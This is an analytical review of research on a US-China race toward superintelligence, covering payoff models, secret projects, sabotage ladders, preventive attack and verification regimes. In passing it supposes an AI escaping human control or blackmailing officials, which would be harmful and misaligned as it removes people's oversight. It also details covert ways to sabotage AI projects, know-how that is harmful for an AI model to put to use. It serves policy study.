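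Two countries that can change pace can also protect an agreement by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this works as long as mutual restraint leaves each better off per round than mutual acceleration. But a country can only punish acceleration that it detects, so a hidden project would weaken the threat.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the United States and China as rivals that can also sabotage each other. In the first version, they interact only once, and mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable.

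Repetition thus has opposite effects in the two papers. Abraham and colleagues' work helps to explain why. If both sides of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round will be the last, cooperation breaks down, because neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, or therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, patient players can sustain cooperation, though nothing guarantees that they will. Root's last version adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. These could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible, playing the same role as a large *c* in the simpler model.

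### When a shared catastrophe stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a greater danger would not slow the race at all. His model covers the end of the race, when either of two players could deploy AGI. The AGI is worth *V*, deploying it costs *I*, and π is the chance that it is aligned. If it is not, both players suffer a loss *D*. The follower receives a share *S* of the prize, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The two payoffs are

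Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines. A player choosing between leading and following can therefore ignore it, and prefers to lead as soon as *V* exceeds

*V*ₚ = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

For deployment to be worth more than nothing, *V* has to exceed a different threshold:

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π)

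Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With a π of 80%, an *I* of 10, a *D* of 200 and no share for the follower, players deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 62.5. If AGI is worth 50, the leader's expected payoff is −10 and the follower's is −40. Raising *D* to 2,000 lowers these payoffs to −370 and −400, but leading is still better by 30. The first threshold stays at 12.5 while the second rises to 512.5, so the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

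Tan compares his model of an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that decides not to strike can expect to survive. It risks the cost of a failed attack only if it attacks, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting does not protect a player from the other player's mistake.

This result depends on the assumption that the other player will deploy if the first one doesn't. If neither deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −10. Tan describes his model as covering a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default. Abraham and colleagues' model gives the same result under this assumption, since *c* also drops out of their comparison when the rival is certain to accelerate. The two papers therefore differ less in their mathematics than in their assumptions about when a government can still influence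 its rival.

The risk of catastrophe cancels out of a government's decision about whether to race only if the probability of catastrophe is also the same regardless of who deploys the AI and how many players are racing. A government that expects its own entry to make both sides more careless has to count the added danger against entering.

Tan relaxes the first of these conditions by supposing that a player thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. This gives the player an extra reason to lead, the "saviour premium", which equals *D* times the difference between its two estimates of π. Because the premium grows with *D*, the player deploys sooner the more it fears a catastrophe. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of building an aligned AGI and its rival a 70% chance. With *D* at 50, the premium is 5, and the threshold for deployment falls from 12.5 to 6.25. With *D* at 200,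 the premium is 20 and the threshold is below zero, so the player would accept a loss to deploy an AGI with no value of its own, just to keep the rival from deploying one it considers less safe.

Tan links the saviour premium to the unilateralist's curse, but the two problems differ. The premium depends on a player's trust in itself, and if two players each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

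Tan's two remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D*, or 400 in the example, to make the developer as cautious as someone who counted both players' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though he thinks a smaller deposit would help. Deposits might work on companies, but there is no authority above the United States and China to hold their money. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need 44% of it. But a winner with complete dominance could stop paying, which is the commitment problem Goldstein found between humans and AI.

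Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of ruin, would not stop the race, because a higher *D* doesn't affect the decision to deploy. But an accident could change players' estimates of π. If they came to think that AGI had only a 50% chance of being aligned, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 20, and they would wait somewhat longer because a prize they might not control is worth less.

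### How the case for racing can defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from two premises held by people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first. Without the second premise, nobody could predict that rivals would race. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either premise is true, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly, even for a state that is ahead.

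A rival that accepts the same premises might attack the project before the system is finished, hoping to keep the war limited. Better security would keep foreign spies from stealing the project's work and erasing its lead, but it would also give the rival more reason to use force.

The first premise also makes losing control of the system more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat the armed forces of any great power could defeat those of its owner. A decisive lead requires a sudden rise in capability, so methods of control that worked on a weaker system might fail, and the builders would have little time to find new ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises used to justify a race make a loss of control more likely and more harmful, but they take no position on how likely it is.

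A state that avoided war and loss of control would still face the concentration of power at home. Katzke and Futerman treat these three dangers as successive barriers, all of which a state would have to get past to win the race in any useful sense.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is a trust dilemma, their name for Jervis's stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that superintelligence would be so dangerous that a state would race to build it only if it expected its rival to race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. When only one cooperates, their printed table gives 2 to the cooperator and 0 to the defector, which would make cooperation the better choice in every case. Their argument requires those two figures to be swapped. A state should then cooperate if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-nine chance of cooperating.

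Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because trust only has to reach a critical level, and that level falls as the benefits of cooperation grow. Whether inspectors could achieve even this depends on facts about data centres and intelligence services that a payoff table doesn't capture.

Another example shows why a state might race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance, so they choose to build. They would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance that China would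 go ahead to less than 10%.

The argument works well against an advocate who is certain superintelligence would be decisive and thinks a race would be fairly safe. But Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that any non-negligible chance of disaster would lead both states to prefer restraint. States often accept small risks for large gains, so their preference depends on the size of the risk.

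### One game, three estimates of risk

Suppose two rivals each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 80. If the race ends without a catastrophe, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. A catastrophe gives both −100. A side that races alone wins, and if both race, each wins half the time. The probability of catastrophe is *p*₁ if one side races and *p*₂ if both do. A side can then expect

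- 100 − 200*p*₁ if it races alone
- −100*p*₁ if it holds back while the other races
- 50 − 150*p*₂ if both race

Unlike Abraham and colleagues' model, this one lets a second racer add to the danger. Three estimates of the risk produce three different games:

| | *p*₁ = 5%, *p*₂ = 20% | *p*₁ = 20%, *p*₂ = 40% | *p*₁ = 30%, *p*₂ = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| It races alone | 90 | 60 | 40 |
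| It holds back while the rival races | −5 | −20 | −30 |
| Both race | 20 | −10 | −40 |
| **Better choice** | Race, whatever the rival does | Hold back if the rival's chance of doing so exceeds one third | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

When the risks are lowest, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with holding back, racing raises a side's payoff by 10 if its rival holds back and by 25 if its rival races. Both sides therefore race and get 20 each, although they would get 80 each if both held back.

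With the middle estimates, the game is a trust dilemma. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 80*q* − 20(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 60*q* − 10(1 − *q*). Holding back is better when 20*q* is greater than 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but call such certainty implausible. In this game, however, a government would race even if it thought the rival had only a 70% chance of racing.

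When the risks are highest, holding back is better even if the rival races, because joining in would double the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 60%. Tan's result can't occur here because each side's choice changes how likely a catastrophe is, so the risk still affects which choice is better.

Other values of *p*₁ and *p*₂ give a fourth game. If a lone racer runs a 5% risk but two racers run a 50% risk, the payoffs are 90 for racing alone, −5 for holding back against a racer, and −25 for racing together. Each side wants to race only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic in their own model, where a second racer adds nothing to *c*. Chicken rewards the side that visibly commits first, so a government in this position would gain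 by announcing its project, since a secret project would not deter the other side from racing.

Much of the dispute over racing is about the size of *p*₁. In this game, racing against a rival that holds back is the better choice only if *p*₁ is below 10%. Hadshar and Davidson estimate the risk from misaligned AI at less than that, while Barnett and Scher think the danger on the present course is far higher. Neither pair was estimating *p*₁ itself, but views of the danger that differ this much could lead well-informed officials to disagree about whether *p*₁ is below 10%. No such race has happened before, so officials have no past cases from which to judge whether the figure is 5% or 20%.

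The level of risk at which racing stops being worthwhile also depends on the stakes. If leaders doubt that an agreement would last and value joint restraint at only 50, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice up to a risk of 25%. If they count a catastrophe as −1,000, it is the better choice only below about 2%. Leaders and citizens may also want different things, because the concentration of power that makes a race dangerous for a country could make it attractive to the person who decides. A president who expects to control the system personally might value winning at 150. With the middle estimates of risk, racing alone would then be worth 100 to him and racing together 5, so he would race whatever the rival did, while his citizens would still be in a trust dilemma.

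### When the two sides hold different beliefs

In the table, both sides agree about the risks. Suppose instead that one government holds the lowest risk estimates and its rival holds the middle ones. The optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The more worried government would have held back with a partner it trusted, but it knows that this one will race, so it races too, because it expects −10 from racing and −20 from holding back.

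If the rival holds the highest estimates, it holds back even though it knows the optimist is racing. The optimist then expects 90, and the worried side expects −30. The worried side would gain a great deal by persuading the optimist that *p*₁ was 20%, because the optimist would then expect only 60 from racing against a side sure to hold back, and would prefer the 80 it would get by holding back too. But a government that was merely losing the race would also warn its rival that racing was too dangerous. The optimist therefore has a reason to discount the warning, and if persuasion fails, the worried side has a motive for sabotage or a preventive attack.

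A race can also start when both sides agree about the risks but don't know that they agree. Suppose both hold the middle estimates, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other holds the lowest ones and will race regardless. Each can still hold back, because a 50% chance of restraint is more than one third. Then one of them discovers that the other has been hiding a large AI project whose purpose is unclear. Suppose an optimistic government would have hidden such a project 60% of the time, and a more worried one would have done so 20% of the time as a precaution. Using Bayes' rule, the discoverer should now put the chance that its rival is an optimist at

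(0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75%

The chance that the rival will hold back is now at most 25%, so the discoverer races. If the project really was a precaution, two governments with the same fears and the same estimates of the danger end up in a race that neither wanted.

Disagreement about who is more careful can have the same effect. Suppose each side thinks the risk is 5% if it races alone, 20% if the other races alone, and 30% if both race. Each expects a payoff of 90 from racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, each expects 5 from racing too and −20 from holding back. So both race, and each believes it is protecting the world from the other's carelessness. An independent test of both systems might show that at least one side was wrong, but each government would first have to let outsiders examine what it had built in secret.

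## Strategic analysis: secrecy, sabotage and preventive attack

Each side's knowledge is an assumption in a formal model, but a real government would have to discover that a rival was secretly building a defensive AI, judge whether the project's lead could become decisive, and choose a response. No state is known to have faced this situation, so strategic analysts reason from nuclear history and the practical needs of AI development, and they reach conflicting conclusions.

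### Could a state hide the project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a state could keep a superintelligence project secret. They expect that satellites would easily spot an American project in a desert compound. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also be difficult to cool, and prohibitively hard to enlarge if the project later needed ten times as many chips.

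Leaks by staff or breaches of computer networks could also reveal the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that a large share of the top researchers in an American project would have to be Chinese nationals, so excluding them for security reasons would deprive the project of much of its talent. They also think spies could follow the work of most AI companies by exploiting one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where only level five can withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A government project would probably have better security, but foreign spies would also try harder to get in.

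The project has to avoid all of these leaks for as long as it lasts. Suppose it needs three years, and its buildings, staff, networks and chip purchases each have an independent 20% chance per year of exposing it. Its chance of staying secret is then 0.8^12, or about 7%. If each yearly risk is only 5%, that chance rises to about 54%.

A state might lower these chances by hiding its project in a commercial data centre that everyone already knows about, rather than in a desert. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and uses a great deal of power, but not whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a weapon. Outsiders can't easily assess datasets and private code either, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

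Hiding may also become easier with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends that the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure to protect them from attack, so he evidently thinks some concealment is possible.

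The evidence that a secret project would be detected is strongest when a state builds a huge new site, and much weaker when it uses existing sites and hides only the purpose of the work. Rivals would then probably know that the state had a large AI industry and suspect that some of it was secret, but they might not know how far the secret part had advanced.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves rely on this uncertainty when they reject a voluntary halt to AI development, arguing that without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. But if states can't detect secret work well enough to trust a halt, they may also struggle to detect it well enough to sabotage it. The tasks differ, though, because a treaty partner wants to know that no secret project exists anywhere, while a saboteur has to find only one.

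### Would a lead be decisive?

A rival that discovers the project has to judge how much the project's lead matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the idea, common among people who favour racing, that an AI system past some threshold gives its owner dominance over everyone below it. They divide progress into a series of capability levels. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over rivals at level 29. Being far ahead would then matter more than being first to any particular level.

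They give several reasons why the gap might stay small. Moving the frontier forward may cost more than catching up. A follower can steal the leader's model or train its own system on the answers the leader's system gives to customers, a method called distillation. Military power depends partly on large numbers of weapons, which factories need time to build.

A hidden system has no public customers, so rivals cannot train their own models on its outputs. They could still steal it, but they would first have to find out where it was. A secret lead might therefore last longer than the lead of a company that sells its best model.

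An intelligence explosion could also widen the gap very quickly. Hendrycks and his co-authors call AI research done entirely by AI systems "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A tenfold speed-up could quickly turn a small lead in capability levels into a decisive one. Suppose that each side normally gains one level a month, the leader is three levels ahead, and a gap of 15 levels would be decisive. At equal speeds, the gap stays at three. If AI doubles the leader's speed, the gap grows by one level a month and becomes decisive after a year. If AI makes the leader ten times faster, the gap becomes decisive in about six weeks. The calculation assumes that the speed-up lasts, although each new level could be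 harder to reach than the one before.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an owner who loses control of the AI has no decisive strategic advantage. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a sudden rise in capability makes losing control more likely. But this would do little to reassure a rival, which would be in danger whether or not the owner kept control.

### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

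The political scientist James Fearon accepts that AI could become superintelligent but doubts that it could free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that even if an invader had a far larger economy or a far better conventional army, it would still be dangerous to invade a state that can destroy a few of the invader's cities.

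He argues that nuclear powers could counter several of the technologies Aschenbrenner expects to defeat nuclear weapons. If AI built a nearly perfect missile shield, the other side could smuggle small nuclear devices into the shielded country in advance, as criminals smuggle drugs. If AI could break into the computers that control nuclear forces, the owners could disconnect those computers from outside networks. Commanders could also choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and no amount of intelligence would let an attacker predict the result.

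An attacker would also have to succeed on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. Suppose the defender has 100 nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives.

These figures hold only if each weapon survives or fails independently. A single flaw in the defender's command system could disable all 100 at once, and a very capable AI might be good at finding such flaws. Disconnecting the system would make this harder. But Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, and adds that the nuclear balance might then be a relatively minor problem.

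Fearon objects to debates in which one side can attribute any power to AI, because no policy could protect anyone from an unlimited list of threats. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare is now a real risk. They are right that Fearon can't rule out an unforeseen method, but a government that wants to risk its own cities on such a method needs better evidence than that nobody has ruled it out.

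Fearon's argument is strongest when the other side has time to respond, so a secret project that suddenly accelerated would be the hardest case for it. Some of his countermeasures, such as disconnected computers, could be in place before anyone knew of a threat. Others, such as new ways to deliver weapons, would take years, and a state has little reason to start on them unless it knows that a rival is close to a breakthrough.

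Nuclear weapons also do not prevent many forms of harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe "subnuclear dominance," in which a state could overpower its adversaries without disabling their nuclear weapons, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with cyberattacks. Fearon thinks nuclear-armed states could still resist threats to their truly vital interests. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally could not rely on this protection.

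Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, points out that even if Fearon is right, leaders could disagree with him and act on their own view. In the same volume, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail.

### MAIM and its ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to turn this fear into a form of deterrence. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. In their account, when a state tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone, its rivals will be at its mercy if it succeeds and in danger if it loses control of the AI, so they prepare to disable the project before it is finished. The state foresees this and holds back, because it would spend a fortune on a system that its rivals would never let it complete.

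They believe that the great powers are already in this position and need no treaty to create it. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they put Beijing in the lead and consider how the United States might reasonably respond. A rival could choose among increasingly severe actions, and each requires it to know something different about a hidden project:

| Step | What the rival could do | What it would need to know |
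|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages, hack their devices and spy on facilities | That a project might exist |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the model, secretly spoil training or make chips fail more often | Which computers the project uses |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code, or launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants | That the project is dangerous enough to justify an open attack |
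| Physical strikes | Destroy data centres or their power plants | Where the important sites are, and whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI | Who owns the project and what they would hate to lose |

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as its model for covert sabotage. The hope is that better cyberattacks would make physical strikes unnecessary. The paper also recommends building large data centres far from cities, agreeing in advance what each step of escalation means, and leaving the sites vulnerable to attack. Similarly, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack.

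The threat of sabotage could also lead states to accept inspections, since owners would want to show that their data centres served only ordinary customers. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules, whereas a human inspector might leave with valuable secrets.

Secrecy weakens this form of deterrence at the start. A leader who is confident that nobody will find the project has little reason to fear sabotage. The threat could still discourage him if his rivals had a reputation for excellent espionage. Otherwise MAIM would take effect only after they discovered the project, and they would then have to stop work already under way.

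### The dispute over red lines

Deterrence is easier when both sides know which act will bring a response. In a RAND critique of MAIM, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr found no obvious point in AI development at which a rival should attack. Mazarr recounts that they feared both sides would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and that misreadings could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

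Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. They think sabotage would clearly be justified at that point. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how destructive it would have to be, but rivals still appear reluctant to test the threshold.

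The act in that example has obvious effects, since everyone would notice if the American power grid failed. But a recursion could happen inside a data centre without any visible change from the outside. It could also begin gradually, as researchers handed over more of their work and approved fewer decisions themselves, and rivals might disagree about when the work had become fully autonomous.

Rivals might also notice a recursion too late to stop it. David Abecassis, writing for MIRI, argued that one could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. A rival that needed two months to confirm a recursion and another month to prepare an attack would have nine months to spare if the recursion lasted a year, but a six-week recursion would end before the rival had confirmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion that fast might require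 earlier red lines, and they think inspections could help enforce them.

An earlier red line would catch more harmless projects. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a rival's secret project is truly close to a recursion. Spies raise the alarm 80% of the time when it is, and 10% of the time when it is not. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

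A government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time. It could instead respond by spying harder or demanding an inspection, but only if it thought it had time.

### Would sabotage stop anyone?

Even a government that identified the right moment might not be able to stop the project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are much more optimistic about sabotage. They point to lax security at most AI laboratories and to chip supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

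How well sabotage works depends largely on the saboteur's goal. Attacking a few huge data centres might delay the strongest system without touching most of the country's AI industry. A project would be harder to stop if it were spread across many sites or had copies of its model in storage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a well-funded project could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses. If this made cyberattacks ineffective, the rival would be left with only physical strikes or wider threats.

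Rehman and his co-authors also doubt that the threat of sabotage would make a state give up. An owner that stops loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage anyway. Suppose the completed system is worth 100 and finishing it costs another 20. If sabotage has a 70% chance of success, continuing is worth 100 × 0.3 − 20 = 10, so the owner continues. Sabotage alone would deter it only with a success rate above 80%. If the saboteur could also inflict other damage worth 50 whenever it succeeded, the value of continuing would fall to −25. To deter the project, a rival may therefore have to threaten something besides the project.

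Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if the owner continued the project. The owner would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it refused inspections and kept fortifying its sites, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. Delay would also have some value if other states used the time to improve their safety research or negotiate.

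The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that MAIM could provide two things nuclear deterrence depends on, reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM requires no retaliation because it works by disabling a project before it becomes dangerous. They also said the owner doesn't need to be able to identify the saboteur, since the risk of losing the project is enough to deter.

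This answer fits badly with another part of their argument. They want early sabotage to show the owner that its rivals are becoming alarmed. But Hendrycks and his original co-authors see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because it can make a cyberattack look like an ordinary failure. An owner who blames bad luck will repeat the run. To send a warning, the saboteur has to reveal that somebody interfered, which lets the owner look for the weakness and perhaps respond.

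### When would a nuclear power attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about races to superintelligence, since governments would have reasons to spy on dangerous projects and sabotage them even if nobody had invented the term. They also deny that sabotage would be aggression, because they consider a bid for total dominance the aggressive act. A state that says it needs the AI only for defence would disagree, and if its rival struck first, both governments could claim self-defence.

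Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of an AI race: war, losing to a rival, and humans losing control of AI altogether. They consider the last a new danger and potentially the worst. War could start without either side deciding to destroy the other's AI programme. A race would encourage governments to automate nuclear decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state could also enter a crisis unaware that secret cyberattacks had already weakened its forces, so both sides might expect to win.

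Rendall and his co-authors doubt there will be a deliberate preventive attack, at least for now. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme. The two leading AI countries also both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. On the risks of preventive attack, they cite Wildeford and Delaney and a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash.

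They think an attack would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Dependence on Taiwan's chip plants increases the danger, because the island's disputed status already raises fears of war between the United States and China.

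The decision to attack depends heavily on how likely the leaders think the project is to lead to their subjugation. Suppose they consider subjugation by a rival as bad as nuclear war, and think an attack would halve the chance of it. If they put that chance at 30%, an attack would reduce it by 15 percentage points, so they would accept up to a 15% risk of nuclear war. If they put it at 2%, they would accept a risk of only 1%. Doubts about superintelligence therefore protect a secret project from attack as long as its progress looks unremarkable, but one alarming report could end that protection.

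Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A country without nuclear weapons would be a safer target, so other states might attack a hidden project there even if none would risk attacking one in China or the United States.

Late discovery would also make an attack more likely. A rival that finds a project early in construction can spend years on espionage, diplomacy and minor sabotage. If it finds the project a month before completion, it has to decide quickly how to respond, with little evidence. Secrecy protects the project for most of its construction but leaves a rival that discovers it late with fewer peaceful options.

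None of this shows that such a project exists. Rendall and his co-authors find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that skilled workers still move between countries and that anyone can download many strong models. This is evidence against an all-out public race, but weaker evidence against a small secret programme, which could exist alongside an open industry.

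### Riding out the danger, or promising restraint

Mueller sorts ways to prevent an attack on an AI project into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. The owner of a project that nobody else knows about can use only protection, by hiding and fortifying the site, because threatening retaliation or offering to share the project's benefits would reveal that it exists.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from the position of a country that can't be sure how AI will develop. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win a race nor to slow one down. It would be useful even against a project nobody has found, because repairing the power grid and protecting nuclear forces make a country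 safer from every rival, including one it has overlooked.

The country has to prepare for weapons it hasn't seen. General measures, such as spare equipment and disconnected control systems, would help against many of them but might be inadequate against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. The strategy therefore depends heavily on Fearon's view that a rival is unlikely to gain such an advantage over a nuclear-armed state.

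Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, through many small steps and sooner in some fields than in others, and he thinks turning discoveries into useful weapons will take years. He thinks the more likely danger is a series of serious incidents, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes control. Bombing a rival's data centres would solve few of these problems.

He proposes what he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists with biological weapons. Each country would also keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, watch the other's progress closely, and make its own society more resilient.

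MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to protect them. He points out that Cold War stability came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and he thinks MAIM reverses this by making first strikes part of deterrence. The better policy depends on how decisive a lead in AI would be. Protecting data centres removes a reason for war if a lead would bring only a modest advantage, but if it would bring complete dominance, protection could let the leader finish the AI system that everyone else fears.

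Hidden projects expose a weakness in Mazarr's plan. He wants both countries to have the best possible knowledge of each other's AI, but he also wants the United States to conceal parts of its own. China would have the same incentive, and each side's concealment would make it harder for the other to gather intelligence. A promise not to attack might survive the discovery of a secret project that looked ordinary, but it would probably be at risk if the project looked like a bid for dominance.

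### Limits that inspectors could check

States could instead agree to limit AI development and let inspectors check for violations. In a trust dilemma, even imperfect checks can make restraint worthwhile. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe several tools, including licences that record the location of every advanced chip, tamper-evident cameras in data centres, and chips that can detect when they cross a border. These are meant mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but they could also help two great powers monitor each other.

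A hidden project could use any chips that inspectors can't account for. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and a dangerous project needs 100,000. To be sure that no such project exists, inspectors have to account for more than 98% of the chips. If better algorithms halve the number needed every year, after three years the project needs only 12,500 chips, and inspectors have to account for more than 99.75%. Rendall and his co-authors expect algorithmic progress to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Verified limits could gain time, but the checks would have to become stricter every year.

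Inspections could also be too intrusive for governments to accept. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military systems can be practically identical. An inspector would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI easy to recognise, for example through watermarks or special hardware, and rewards compliant firms with access to markets.

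A secret project would omit the watermark. But if most military systems carried one, finding an unmarked military system would be strong evidence that its owner had something to hide. Today, a rival could infer much less from the same discovery. Jervis expected a similar warning when states can distinguish attacking forces from defensive ones.

Cooperation on safety research would be easier to arrange. Rendall et al. point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish methods that prevent this, and could do so without admitting that it had a project. The methods would make a hidden system safer without making its owner less likely to use it against others.

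### Would moving faster be safer?

Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She notes that similar uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away and argues that faster progress toward it could shorten the dangerous period.

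She also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstanding. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect an adversary. Rivals that shared some methods and assumptions might reach similar forecasts without sharing their whole systems. Leaders who could see how their actions looked to the other side would be less likely to start a war by mistake.

The benefit of moving faster depends on whether the yearly risk stays the same. If there is a 4% chance of a serious crisis each year, the total risk is 56% over 20 years but only 18% over five. If rushing raises the yearly risk to 15%, the five-year total is also 56%, so moving faster doesn't reduce the total risk.

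Brundage gives reasons to expect the yearly risk to rise. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, had policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Some companies used to hold back new models for many months, while more recent reports often describe outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change but thinks competition does too. He also expected AI to outperform people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. If he is right about the pace, the period Kreps wants to shorten is already far shorter than she assumes.

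Kreps makes her argument conditional on transparency, meaning that governments can see signs of progress such as test results and how much computing power a project uses. She acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival hides, and she suggests proceeding in small, verifiable steps. A secret crash programme would provide the speed without the transparency, leaving its rivals even less time to work out what they faced.

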